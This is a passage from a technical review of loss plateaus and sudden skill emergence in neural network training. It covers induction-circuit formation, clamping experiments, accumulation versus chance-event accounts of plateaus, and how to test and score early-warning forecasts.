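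The researchers then tried two other methods on the saved checkpoints. In the first, they added or subtracted the components for particular properties, such as "blue", in the model's internal activations. In the second, "overprompting", they asked for a more intense blue than they wanted. Both methods worked in all five runs from about step 6,000.

These interventions failed on earlier checkpoints, so even if they give the model part of the answer, it must have learned something by step 6,000 that it lacked before. Park and colleagues also took the prompt-processing component of a finished model and put it into earlier checkpoints. Ordinary prompts then began to work at about the same point in training as the interventions. This suggests that the model could already draw the right image by then, but still had to learn to connect the prompt to that ability.

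This connection may never form. In a test on celebrity photographs, interventions could make the model draw women with hats from around step 500,000, but ordinary prompts still couldn't by step 2 million. Anyone who had taken the intervention's success as a sign that ordinary prompts would soon work would have been wrong for the rest of that run, even though the hidden ability was real.

The hidden ability also appeared suddenly. Before about step 6,000, none of the methods could elicit the small blue circle, so they revealed the skill earlier but gave no gradual measure of its development. Park and colleagues contrast this with grokking, where internal measures improve gradually. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* also finds that attention in small transformers changes gradually before the loss drops.

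## How do the parts of an attention circuit form during a plateau?

On several tasks, a transformer leaves its plateau only once its attention heads connect the right tokens. Researchers have investigated this process by scoring individual heads at successive checkpoints and by clamping parts of a circuit during training to see how quickly the rest develops. The best-studied example is the induction circuit, in which a previous-token head and an induction head together copy an earlier pattern.

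### Why neither head helps alone

A typical sequence in the missing-label task that Singh and colleagues used is A 0 B 1 A. The letters stand for images of handwritten characters and the digits for labels, which change at random from one sequence to the next. The correct output here is 0. The previous-token head adds the following information:

| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head |
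|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | – |
| 2 | 0 | "preceded by A" |
| 3 | B | "preceded by 0" |
| 4 | 1 | "preceded by B" |
| 5 | A | "preceded by 1" |

The induction head then matches the A at position 5 to the added "preceded by A" information at position 2 and copies the label from there.

With five possible labels, blind guessing gives a loss of log 5 ≈ 1.61. The network soon narrows the choice to the two labels in the sequence and reaches the plateau at log 2 ≈ 0.69. A previous-token head alone can't lower the loss further, because it only adds the information that label 1 came just before the last image, and 1 is correct only half of the time. The information at position 2 would identify the correct label, but no head uses it yet.

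An induction head alone also fails. Without the added information, positions 2 and 4 contain only labels, which don't match A. Position 1 matches A, but it contains no label because a position can't hold information about later tokens.

### The discovery of induction heads

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic first described induction heads in 2021, in small two-layer transformers. In 2022, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, tracked them through the training of 34 transformers. The researchers gave each model sequences of random tokens that repeated, and scored every head by how much it attended to the token that followed the current one the last time it appeared. They also measured how much each model gained from a longer context, by subtracting its loss on the 500th token of a text from its loss on the 50th.

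This gain rose from below 0.15 to about 0.4 in the narrow window when the ability to copy appears. A gain of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th token, in geometric mean. The head scores rose abruptly in the same window. One-layer models, which can't form the circuit, showed neither change. The large models had only 15 checkpoints, too few to tell which change came first.

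On ordinary text, the loss curve had a small bump as it fell, not a plateau. Some predictions got worse. For example, the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* mentions "Mrs Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter", and after the transition the models wrongly predicted a third "Dursley".

An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each position it can attend to. Where the two match, it copies information, called the value, from that position. Olsson and colleagues also intervened on the circuit's formation by changing the architecture so that each key could combine information from a token and the one before it. This makes a separate previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then learned to use a longer context, and deeper models learned to do so earlier than usual.

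This experiment is better evidence of how the ability develops than removing heads from a finished model. As Barez and colleagues point out, removing a head shows only that the model needs it at that checkpoint. But the altered architecture might also help in other ways, so the experiment doesn't prove that induction heads account for the whole gain in large models.

### Clamping the parts of the circuit

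Singh and colleagues tested the parts more directly in a transformer with two attention layers, eight heads in each, and no other hidden layers. They divided the induction circuit into five computations:

1. A head in the first layer attends to the previous token.
2. It copies that token's information to the current position.
3. A head in the second layer reads its query, keys and values from the right parts of the activations.
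4. It matches the query with the right key.
5. It copies the corresponding value to the output.

They then looked for groups of computations that the network learns without a plateau when everything else is in place. Freezing finished weights, the obvious method, gave inconsistent results. When they froze the first layer of a trained network and trained a new second layer, learning was much faster if both layers came from the same random initialisation. Different networks store the same information in different directions, so a finished part from one network may not work in another.

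They therefore fixed the activations instead. They clamped the attention of a previous-token head by setting its attention to the previous token to 1. They clamped the whole head by running the network twice on each sequence. In the first pass, the second layer received A A 0 B A, the output of a perfect previous-token head with the last image left in place, and they saved the resulting attention. In the second pass, the second layer used this attention on the original sequence, A 0 B 1 A. They clamped matching by making the induction head attend only to the correct label, and copying by using the head's attention scores for the two labels directly as the network's output scores.

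| Clamped parts | Parts still to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | Long plateau, then an abrupt drop |
| Previous-token attention only | Nearly all | Almost unchanged |
| Whole previous-token head | Matching and copying | Abrupt drop, lasting about three eighths as long |
| Copying | Previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about a quarter as long |
| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Close to exponential |
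| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential decline |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three interacting subcircuits cause the abrupt drop: the previous-token head (computations 1 and 2), matching (computation 4, with the queries and keys from 3) and copying (computation 5, with the values from 3). Earlier work had focused on the first two and assumed that copying was easy.

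The evidence for copying and matching is direct, because the researchers trained each with the other parts fixed. They didn't train the previous-token head this way, so its smooth development is an inference. Clamping that head also made the task somewhat easier than with a real one, because the second layer received the added information separately instead of mixed with the original tokens.

Even a partly formed component of the circuit helps the network learn. In another experiment, the researchers fixed one induction head's attention at different levels of accuracy. The more the head attended to the correct label, the more the usual plateau gave way to a smooth exponential decline in loss, consistent with the product model. A head that attended only to the wrong label also removed the plateau, because the network learned to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one. A head with a low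 score can therefore still be useful.

Attention to the previous token is useful, but learning slowed severely when the researchers forced all eight heads in the first layer to attend this way. They suspect that some of these heads normally help with copying.

### Many heads, and the effect of the data

Scores for single heads can also mislead because the circuit is redundant. All eight heads in the second layer came to behave at least partly like induction heads. Removing the strongest from the trained network reduced accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, and removing any other had almost no effect. Yet the strongest head alone achieved 98% accuracy.

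Each of the eight heads could learn the task when the others were switched off throughout training, but more slowly than the full set. The head that learned fastest alone also formed first in the full network, but the others didn't form in the order their individual speeds would suggest. How fast a head learns alone therefore doesn't reliably predict when it will form in the full network.

Different changes to the data slowed different parts of the circuit. With more image classes, the loss dropped later, and clamping showed that matching took longer to learn while copying was learned as fast as before. More labels also delayed the drop, but copying took longer to learn and matching was unaffected. In both cases the ordinary loss curve mainly shifted to the right, so it didn't show which part was slower. Clamping only the previous-token head didn't show this either, because both changes then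 slowed the learning of the rest of the circuit.

Clamped networks learn quickly, so researchers might use them to study how a change in the data affects one part of the circuit without waiting through a full plateau. For example, Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, though they didn't test this in a language model.

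### An order of development

Clamping doesn't explain how the first part can start to develop while the others are missing. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explain this for a simplified two-layer transformer in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. The transformer receives N item-label pairs followed by one of the items, and has to output that item's label. The researchers prove that 19 numbers are enough to describe the network throughout training if all weights start at zero. In experiments, only three of these numbers grew large, and they correspond to copying, matching and previous-token attention. When the researchers allowed only these three to change, the network learned slightly faster.

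With further assumptions, including that the question always concerns the last pair, they prove that the three parts develop in a fixed order:

1. **Copying.** An attention head with zero weights attends equally to all tokens, so its output is their average. The correct label makes up 1/(2N + 1) of that average, or 1/41 with 20 pairs. Copying the average to the output therefore lowers the loss slightly, and copying develops in a time proportional to N.
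2. **Matching.** The untrained first layer also averages the tokens up to each position. The average at a label's position includes the item just before it, which gives the second layer a faint signal to match. This signal is weak, so matching takes a time proportional to N².
3. **Previous-token attention.** With the other two in place, the first layer receives a strong gradient and soon learns to attend to the previous token. The total time is still proportional to N².

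Doubling the number of pairs should therefore make the whole process take about four times as long when N is large, which matches the experiments. Unlike the product model, this network starts to learn even if all its parts are exactly zero, because untrained attention still transmits some information, so it doesn't need lucky initial weights.

This order fits the plateau at a loss of log 2 in Singh and colleagues' experiments. A network that copies an average of its context can give each of the two labels half the probability before it can identify the correct one. But copying must still have been incomplete then, because clamping it shortened the plateau. Previous-token attention forms last in the simplified model, so it would be a poor early warning sign.

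### The moving-window sum

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, by Gopalani and Hu, studies a task that needs only one layer of attention. The network receives 16 numbers from 1 to 16, followed by a separator, and has to output 16 numbers. The first output copies the first input. Every later output is the sum of the input at the same position and the previous input, modulo 17. For example, inputs that start 5, 14, 9 require outputs that start 5, 2, 6, because 5 + 14 = 19 and 14 + 9 = 23.

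The network has one layer with a single attention head and trains on 256 new sequences at each step. Gopalani and Hu left out the softmax, the function that normally turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Others had argued that the softmax can cause abrupt learning by making gradients vanish, so leaving it out removes one possible explanation. The plateau remained, though it was longer in networks with the softmax.

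For each output, the solution needs attention to only one or two inputs, so the researchers could measure progress directly. If A_ij is the attention paid to token j when the network computes output i, and Ω is the set of relevant pairs, the attention progress measure is

APM = (sum of |A_ij| over the pairs in Ω) / (sum of |A_ij| over all pairs).

The absolute values are necessary because attention without a softmax can be negative. Suppose an output has attention 3 and −1 on its two relevant inputs, and the absolute values elsewhere add up to 4. Its share of relevant attention is then (3 + 1)/(3 + 1 + 4) = 0.5. If attention were equally strong everywhere, the measure would be about 0.08, counting only the output positions.

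During training, the measure rose steadily from near 0 to near 0.8. It was already growing noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss was barely falling. However, the measure does not depend on signs, so a head that combined the two relevant inputs in an unhelpful way could still get the maximum score.

### What the network does during the plateau

The network learned the first output early, since it only has to copy one number. Its other outputs were mostly repetitions. Within about 50 steps, the share of outputs that equalled the next one rose to about 80%. The share in correct answers is only about 6%, so the network hadn't simply learned to repeat from the data.

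The model's activations also became repetitive. Just before the output step, the average cosine similarity between positions, excluding the first output, rose to about 0.95, where 1 means that the activations point in the same direction. The activations were distinct before the attention layer and nearly parallel after it. The rest of the network therefore received almost the same information at every position and could hardly produce different answers.

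Repetition and similarity both began to fall during the plateau, while the attention measure was rising. Unlike the attention measure, they can be computed without knowing the solution. Their fall shows that the network is leaving a degenerate state, but not which skill it is about to learn.

Gopalani and Hu found similar behaviour on other tasks:

- In running totals, where the researchers made sure that neighbouring outputs always differed, the network used only a few distinct numbers during the plateau, and the similarity between positions reached 0.8.
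- When rearranging a sequence in a given order, it first produced the right tokens in the wrong order.
- When the correct answer was simply the first input repeated 16 times, the loss had no noticeable plateau. Gopalani and Hu suggest that networks repeat themselves early in training because repetition is easy to learn.

A partial solution can be a sign of learning, but it may also prolong the plateau by delaying the full solution. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) trained transformers on sequences in which each token depends on the one before. The models first gave every token the same probability, then predicted from how often each token had appeared in the sequence, and finally switched quickly to predicting from pairs of neighbouring tokens. The paper reports evidence that the simpler solutions delay the final one.

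### Is attention the bottleneck?

To test whether the plateau occurs because attention forms slowly, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on relevant inputs by a constant c during training, for every output except the first. With c = 10 from the start, the network learned faster, and the similarity between positions peaked briefly at about 0.6. When the multiplication began at step 25, 50 or 75, the similarity dropped immediately. With c = 0.5 or 0.2, the plateau lasted much longer and the network's output remained repetitive.

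These results show that attention affects how long the plateau lasts, but they do not separate two effects. Multiplying an attention value by 10 strengthens the signal from that input and multiplies the gradient that trains the value. The network may learn faster because it has better attention, because it improves that attention faster, or both.

A second set of experiments avoids this problem by freezing finished parts from a normal run and training the rest from new random weights.

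| Frozen from the start | Result |
|---|---|
| Embeddings, and the query and key weights | No significant plateau; similarity peaks at about 0.45 |
| Embeddings, and all attention weights | No significant plateau, slightly faster learning; similarity peaks at about 0.15 |
| The hidden layer after attention | Plateau, repetition and high similarity remain |
| Embeddings and the output layer | Plateau, repetition and high similarity remain |

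The attention experiments also included finished embeddings, but finished embeddings alone didn't remove the plateau, so the attention weights must have made the difference. Which part starts out finished matters a great deal here, unlike in the product model with equal parts. The later layers learn quickly once they receive the right inputs, but attention learns slowly even when the later layers are finished.

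The failure of the finished hidden layer is weaker evidence than the success of finished attention, because a frozen layer needs inputs in the format of the network it came from, and new attention weights have to learn to reproduce that format. Singh and colleagues had this problem when they froze weights. The hidden layer's task may therefore contribute more to the plateau than the experiment suggests.

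Still, like Gopalani and Hu, Singh and colleagues removed the plateau when they fixed the induction head's attention on the correct label, leaving only copying to learn. Fixing the attention of a previous-token head hardly helped, because the network still had to learn the attention that selects the answer. "Attention" is therefore too broad a description of the bottleneck in a circuit with several layers. Gopalani and Hu do not explain why attention is slow to learn on these tasks or how the speed of learning relates to a task's difficulty.

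### Repetition in early language models

Gopalani and Hu looked for the same behaviour in Pythia and OLMo-2, two older families of open language models with published training checkpoints. They gave the models 100 school-level science questions, had them generate eight tokens per question, and compared the activations that produced those tokens.

In four Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the average similarity started at 0.4 to 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. Many answers consisted of one repeated token, such as a line break. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, similarity was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest available checkpoint, and fell to about 0.43 by step 600.

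These findings are about repetition and collapsed activations, not attention progress. Computing the attention measure requires a list of the relevant tokens for every output, and no such list exists for ordinary text. The collapse also happened at the start of training, before the models had learned much, so it doesn't show that similar signs would precede a particular skill later.

### When one component gets worse

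Component scores don't always rise during a plateau. In *Breaking through the Learning Plateaus of In-context Learning in Transformer*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on pictures of objects that vary in six properties, such as shape, size and colour. The labels in each sequence depend on one property, which the network has to work out from the examples and then read from a new picture.

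Separate probes measured these two abilities. The "weights" score measures how well a probe can read all six properties of a picture from the activations. The "context" score measures how well it can identify the hidden property. When each property value always had the same label, both scores rose during training. When the labels changed at random between sequences, the network had a long plateau. The context score rose along with accuracy, but the weights score fell below its value in the untrained network and stayed there.

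Fu and colleagues' explanation resembles the product model. As long as the network can't identify the hidden property, reading pictures better hardly improves its answers, so training does little to improve its reading. This explains why the score might stay flat, but not why it falls. It may fall because early training discards some of the information that an untrained network preserves, before the network has a use for it.

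They then tried to improve the weights component directly:

- A few epochs of training with fixed labels removed the initial plateau after the switch to random labels.
- A half-and-half mixture of the two kinds of data left no pronounced plateau. With this mixture, a model with 6.7 million parameters was about as accurate after 20 epochs as one with 13.9 million trained for 50 epochs on random labels only.
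- An additional loss that rewarded the network for representing the six properties also sped up learning considerably. A similar loss for the hidden property had little effect.

Reading pictures was evidently a bottleneck on this task, but the last comparison doesn't rule out the context component as a second one. The network must read the properties of the example pictures before it can find which property the labels follow, so a loss on the context component can't help much while the network reads pictures poorly.

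The method carried over only partly to language. In a task based on film reviews, the mixture performed worse than random labels alone for the first 30 epochs and better after about 35. In another task, the network had to pick a word by its position in a list, and the additional loss shortened the plateau.

Across versions of the picture task, networks with lower weights scores had longer plateaus, in a roughly linear relationship. This helps explain why some plateaus lasted longer, but Fu and colleagues measured the scores after 50 epochs, when the plateaus had already ended, which was too late to forecast them.

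## Is a loss plateau ever truly flat?

If ordinary gradient descent ends a plateau, the loss can't have been exactly flat. Carries, attention patterns and the weights on secret bits also change before the loss visibly drops. Researchers disagree about whether these changes bring the end of the plateau closer, or whether it ends through a chance event that could happen at any time.

### Four meanings of "flat"

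People use the word "flat" for four different claims, which call for different evidence.

| Claim | What would refute it | Evidence from the experiments above |
|---|---|---|
| Constant loss: the loss doesn't change at all | Any slope in the exact loss | In the product model, the loss falls by 1.4% while the parts double |
| Undetectable change: the loss changes by less than the measurement noise | A larger or better-chosen test set | Often true of the loss, even while probes and attention measures improve |
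| Uninformative gradient: the gradient doesn't point towards the solution | A gradient that differs between right and wrong parts | The Fourier gap separates secret bits from irrelevant ones |
| Memoryless training: the state of training says nothing about the time left | Runs that share a state finish at similar times | Parity runs with the same initial weights finish at similar times |

Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the sum of the squared gradients of all the weights. If the loss is constant, every gradient is zero and the weights never move again. Only noise could end such a plateau, by pushing the weights across a level region until they reach a slope.

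*Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) derives a formula for the loss on one plateau in networks whose units square their weighted sums. With two hidden units, a target built from two such units, and 10,000 inputs, the loss is roughly 1.5 − 0.0001·e^(4t) if the network starts out almost unrelated to the target. The subtracted term grows tenfold every 0.58 units of time from the start, but it is too small to notice until it reaches about 0.01.

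Whether we can detect a change depends on the test as much as on the network. For example, a rise in accuracy from 50% to 50.1% stands out from sampling noise only with about a million test examples.

The gradient can be informative even when the loss curve is nearly flat, because the curve's slope depends on the square of the gradient. In the parity example with 51 inputs and 4 secret bits, the gradient on each secret bit is about 0.0011, and the squares of all the gradient's entries add up to about 0.000005. With batches of 32, it takes about 12,000 steps to identify the secret bits. At a learning rate of 0.01, the loss would fall by only about 0.0006 over those steps if the gradient stayed the same.

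The time a training run has spent on a plateau can help predict when the plateau will end, even if the loss is constant and the gradient is useless. For example, a program that checks a fixed list of triples has fewer left to check as it runs. But noise may be equally likely at any moment to free a network trapped in a dip in the loss surface, even though the network has gradients and its loss fluctuates.

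### Accumulation or coincidence

According to the accumulation view, the parts of a skill grow steadily during the plateau. Barak and colleagues write that gradient descent "sequentially amplifies progress" on parity. On this view, the loss falls late because the parts must first grow large enough to outweigh everything else. A network whose parts have grown further therefore has less time left before the drop.

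The chance-event view holds that the parts have to coincide. The independent researcher Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, argues that a skill appears when the last parts of its circuit line up in a single random attempt, and that "getting all but one right is worth nothing". The model comes from the physics of freezing. Pure water can stay liquid below 0 °C until enough molecules happen to form a crystal that is large enough to grow. Dong gives the rate at which a circuit forms as

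J = N × ν × σ(c) × e^(−βK) − D.

N is the number of places in the network where the circuit could form, and ν is the rate of attempts at each place. The factor σ(c) grows with c, the share of the training data that requires the skill, and is zero below a minimum share. D is the rate at which half-formed circuits dissolve. The exponential is the chance that K parts line up at once. If each part lines up in one attempt in ten, three line up together once in 1,000 attempts and four once in 10,000, which corresponds to β = 2.3.

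The formula rests on three assumptions:

- Training behaves like a random process that soon forgets where it has been on the plateau. Dong notes that nobody has proved this for transformers.
- Partial progress on some of the parts doesn't accumulate.
- The parts line up independently of one another.

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, apply a similar idea to grokking. In their account, weight decay creates a barrier because a small amount of a new feature increases the weight penalty more than it reduces the error, and only noise can carry the network across. They trained three-layer linear networks with 170 weights on data with two features. Networks that started from random weights learned both features in about 10 epochs. One that started in a state containing only the stronger feature stayed there for about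 5,500 epochs and then abruptly learned the other.

Across different learning rates, the logarithm of the escape time rose linearly with the ratio of batch size to learning rate, as the physics of barrier crossing predicts. The fitted barrier was about 50 times as high as the lowest one the researchers had calculated, a difference they attribute to the network's many other dimensions. The experiment shows that a barrier can produce a long plateau with a sudden end. But the researchers created the trap themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that networks fall into such traps during ordinary training.

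### A theorem about incomplete predictors

Dong supports the claim about partial progress with a theorem on parity. The theorem shows that any predictor that ignores at least one relevant bit, for example one that uses only two of three, does no better than chance. Such a predictor's loss can't fall below log 2, and the population gradient does not favor any change that relies only on the bits it uses.

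The theorem is consistent with the gradient signal that Barak and colleagues found, because that signal comes from units connected to all the inputs. In the example with five inputs, where bits 1 and 2 are secret, a ReLU unit with all its weights at 1 has a gradient of −0.1875 on the weight of each secret bit. If we disconnect bit 2 from the unit, the gradient on every remaining weight is exactly zero, as the theorem predicts. If we leave bit 2 connected but set its weight to zero, the gradient on that weight is −0.1875 again. Gradient descent therefore strengthens bit 2 first, and bit 1 has a nonzero gradient as soon as bit 2 has some weight.

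The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support Dong's conclusion that the assumption about partial progress is "exact by construction" in this task. A predictor with no access to one bit gains nothing from the others, but a network with weak access to every bit can strengthen its access to all of them together. Untrained transformers have this weak access to every token, and weak parts strengthen one another in the same way in the product model.

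Dong discusses the parity signal too, and argues that the two mechanisms need similar numbers of steps but produce different distributions of waiting times.

### How to test for memory

If a run has a constant 1 in 1,000 chance of learning the skill at each step, then after 5,000 failed steps the expected wait is still another 1,000 steps, as with the program that guesses triples at random. If progress accumulates instead, the expected wait shrinks as the run goes on.

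One test is to train many networks and plot when they finish. If a network has the same chance of finishing at every step, finishing times follow an exponential distribution, in which the first steps are the most likely time to finish and the standard deviation equals the mean. Finishing times cluster around a typical value if networks instead progress steadily from similar starting points. None of the million parity runs finished near the start, which rules out a constant chance from the first step. The networks could still have gone through a period of preparation, followed by a wait that had the same chance of ending at every step.

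An exponential distribution of finishing times does not prove that individual runs have no memory. Each run's initial weights could determine when it finishes, and those times could happen to be exponentially distributed. To tell the difference, researchers can save a checkpoint during the plateau and continue training from it many times, with different random data each time.

| | Constant chance at every step | Finishing time fixed by the initial weights |
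|---|---|---|
| Finishing times across seeds | Exponential, with a mean of 1,000 steps | Exponential, with a mean of 1,000 steps |
| Copies branched from one checkpoint | Times left vary widely and average 1,000 steps | All copies finish at about the same step |
| Copies branched 300 steps later | Times left still average 1,000 steps | All copies have 300 fewer steps left |

Each copy needs the optimiser's stored values as well as the weights, and the learning rate should stay constant, because changing it could alter the chance of success. Barak and colleagues ran a version of this test by training repeatedly from the same initial weights. Branching at several points during the plateau would also show whether the outcome becomes more certain as training continues.

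Pooling different runs can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose half of the runs have a 1 in 200 chance of succeeding at each step, and the other half have a 1 in 2,000 chance. Each run's chance stays constant, but the average remaining wait rises from 1,100 steps at the start to about 1,980 for runs still unfinished after 1,000 steps, because nearly all the fast runs have succeeded by then.

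A run that has not learned a skill when training stops might have learned it with more steps. *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (2026) studied recurrent networks that stay at chance for hundreds or thousands of steps and then improve sharply. Changing only the learning-rate schedule turned eight failed seeds into successes. With a constant learning rate and a limit of 2,000 steps, eight of 16 runs succeeded and another five were partway through the transition when training stopped. Dropping unfinished runs from the analysis makes the typical wait before improvement look too short, by 15 to 19% in Dong's experiments.

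### What the waiting times show

Dong measured waiting times in two-layer transformers, using 60 seeds for each setting. The waits varied more, relative to their mean, as the skill became harder to learn. In the easiest setting, the standard deviation was only 7% of the mean. In the two hardest settings it was about 90%, not counting an initial delay, which is close to the 100% of a memoryless process. However, each seed had its own initial weights, so the result doesn't show that individual runs were memoryless. Dong describes it as a consistency test rather than a proof.

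The hardest settings also tested a different skill from the intended one. The network was supposed to add up the previous K tokens, modulo 64. With K = 3, the tokens 5, 9 and 2 give 16, and the next sum is 9 + 2 + 16 = 27. The network can also get 27 by doubling the latest token and subtracting the one K places before it (2 × 16 − 5), a shortcut that needs only two tokens however large K is. Dong found that networks learned the true sum for K = 2 and the shortcut for K = 3 and above, and withdrew the affected estimates of how much training each part takes. The irregular waits are still a real finding, but for a skill with two parts.

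In the hardest settings, doubling the number of attention heads in Dong's networks shortened the plateau by more than half, as expected if each head is another place where the circuit could form. On parity, by contrast, Barak and colleagues found that extra width soon stopped helping. Dong's result doesn't prove that the heads found the circuit by random search, because having more heads also makes it more likely that one starts near the right pattern and has less progress to accumulate.

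Dong's most distinctive experiment used parity, for which there is no such shortcut. The networks first learned some of the relevant bits and then had to learn the rest. With three bits missing, the median wait was 4,550 steps for a parity of three bits, 6,225 for four and 5,412 for five. The wait seemed to depend on the number of missing bits, not the total number of bits, although the margins of error were wide. But the product model predicts the same, because parts that are already learned don't lengthen its plateau.

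Dong's test on the Pythia language models has a similar limitation. Removing one attention head from a circuit left a median of 17% of the skill, while removing a random head outside the circuit left all of it. This shows the finished circuit needs its heads together, which is true under either view. Dong also counts a head as part of the circuit only if removing it destroys the skill, so the method guarantees some of the drop.

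Dong estimates that β is only about 0.23 in those language models, so each additional part makes the wait about 26% longer. In the parity task, one more part made the wait at least 11 times as long. So even by Dong's account, circuits in real language models don't form through a blind search for a rare coincidence.

*Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) counts against simple versions of both views. If noise carries a network over a barrier, more noise should shorten the plateau, but the paper found that the plateau lasted up to 3.6 times as long in noisier settings. It also tested whether the network solves groups of examples one after another. Halfway through the plateau, the network had not yet reached 80% on any group, which rules out group-by-group progress in the answers but not gradual growth in the weights.

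*Feature Lottery?* (2026) describes the grokking plateau as a slow departure from a saddle point. In all 15 of its runs, the conditions for generalising were in place within 60 steps, but the networks then spent thousands of steps near the saddle. Doubling the weight decay shortened this period by a factor of about 2.3, and a power law fitted the escape times better than the barrier formula. Noise can affect when a run leaves a saddle even without a barrier, so accumulation and chance can both contribute to the same plateau.

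### Skills that appear at different times

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. It tested each skill with a single prompt, such as a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number. A model counted as having the skill if it ranked the correct next token first.

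Models of the same size learned to complete the repeated string at widely different times, and some smaller models hadn't learned it when training ended at step 143,000. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs with different seeds learned it. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Most checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so the rise may have been more gradual than it looked. Early gains are also hard to see on a plot of probability, such as an increase from 0.0001 to 0.001, which lowers the loss on that token by 2.3.

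To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues took attention patterns from the first successful checkpoint and inserted them into the checkpoint before it. Patterns from 16 heads were enough to recover most of the gain in probability. The rest of the earlier model could evidently already use the right attention patterns, so some parts of the skill were in place before the model could perform it. This is evidence only about the last part of the plateau, just before the jump.

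"Randomly" in the paper's title refers to variation across seeds, which doesn't imply that each run had a constant chance of success at every step. Different initial weights could determine when each model acquires the skill, in which case its internal state would show how close the model is to acquiring it. Emergence times also varied between prompts for the same skill, so measuring a skill with a single prompt adds some variation.

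Dong presents a forecast of induction circuits as a counterexample to the claim that timing is random. In five Pythia models, the circuit took about 1.24 times as long to appear as its previous-token head. Using that fixed ratio, Dong predicted the timing in six other models with a median error of 5%. The two findings are compatible, because timing can vary randomly between seeds and still be predictable from the state of each run. If the wait after the previous-token head were memoryless, the typical error would be about 12% of the total time. The forecast was more accurate than that, but six models are too few to rule out luck.

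### Choosing a measure after the outcome is known

Many quantities drift throughout training, including the size of the weights and the sharpness of attention. Someone who already knows when a skill appeared can nearly always find a quantity that rose beforehand and choose a threshold that fits the timing. A useless measure has a 1 in 120 chance of ranking five runs in the order they finished, so about eight out of 1,000 such measures will do so.

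Ecologists have met the same problem in their search for warning signs of sudden collapse. Some test a warning sign only on historical cases that they chose because a collapse occurred. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares this mistake to a criminal case in which a court confused the chance that an innocent person would fit the evidence with the chance that a person who fits it is innocent. The first can be small even when the second is not, because many innocent people may fit the evidence.

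Suppose that 20 of 100 training runs learn a skill, and that a measure rises beforehand in 19 of them but also rises in 60 of the 80 runs that fail. Only 24% of the 79 runs with a rising measure succeed. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the usual warning signs even though no sudden transition follows.

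Looking backwards from the transition can make a chance event seem gradual. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) points out that systems that happen to make an unusually large random excursion also show rising variance, a standard warning sign. If researchers line up training runs by the moment of success and average the measure across runs at each earlier step, they may see a steady climb even if each run had the same chance of success throughout the plateau. A better test is to group runs by the value of the measure at a fixed step and compare how much longer each group takes to succeed.

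The basic control is to fix the measure and its threshold in advance, then test them on new runs, including runs that fail. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) likewise examines whether a signal separates honey bee colonies that collapse from those that survive. For neural networks, the control run on random labels serves a similar purpose. Researchers can also block the skill in some runs to check whether a measure responds to that skill in particular.

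Another control is to replace the chosen measure with arbitrary ones of the same kind. Dong's forecasts were off by 8.7% using the previous-token head and by 42.5%, no better than guessing, using 200 randomly chosen heads instead. Baherwani and colleagues chose 16 heads based on the heads' effect on a known outcome, so they checked whether different prompts led to the same heads. In the 410-million-parameter models, the sets chosen for different prompts shared about 23% of their combined heads on average, compared with 5% for random sets.

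## Can a progress measure predict when a skill will appear?

In the modular addition run, the excluded loss started to rise about 8,000 epochs before the network generalised. Someone who saw that rise would have known that something was changing, but not whether the test loss would drop in 1,000 epochs, in 50,000 or never. A forecast needs a rule for predicting from the curve when the drop will come, and a record of how often the rule is wrong. Few measures have such a record. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint on small models, is the most thorough attempt to compile one. Its forecasts were quite accurate for one skill, copying with an induction circuit.

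### What turns a warning into a forecast

To score a rule such as "raise an alarm when the measure first exceeds 0.1", we first need to define when the skill appears in a way that doesn't depend on the rest of the run, for example as the first time accuracy exceeds 99%. The lead time is the number of steps from the alarm to that point. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs that raise an alarm among those in which the skill never appears.

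Lead time and false-alarm rate should be reported together because it is easy to improve either one by making the other worse. For example, a rule that raises an alarm at step 1 of every run has the longest possible lead time but a false-alarm rate of 100%.

If the rule also predicts a range of steps for the event, interval coverage is the share of runs in which the event falls inside that range. A 90% interval should contain the event in about nine runs out of ten. The researcher has to fix the measure, its threshold and the width of the interval in advance.

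Many studies report a rank correlation instead, which is 1 if the runs raise their alarms in the same order in which they learn the skill. This can be misleading, as three invented runs show:

| Skill appears at step | Alarm under rule A | Alarm under rule B |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 5,950 | 5,000 |
| 6,500 | 6,450 | 5,700 |
| 7,000 | 6,950 | 5,900 |

Both rules have a rank correlation of 1. Rule A is more regular, but it gives only 50 steps' notice, so it detects the event as it happens. Rule B gives 800 to 1,100 steps' notice.

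The choice of failed runs also matters, because an alarm might have been right if the run simply ended too early. Howe therefore also trained blocked runs, in which any alarm is certainly false because the skill can't form. Either the skill never helps on the training data, or the network lacks a part that the skill requires.

### Whether a run will succeed

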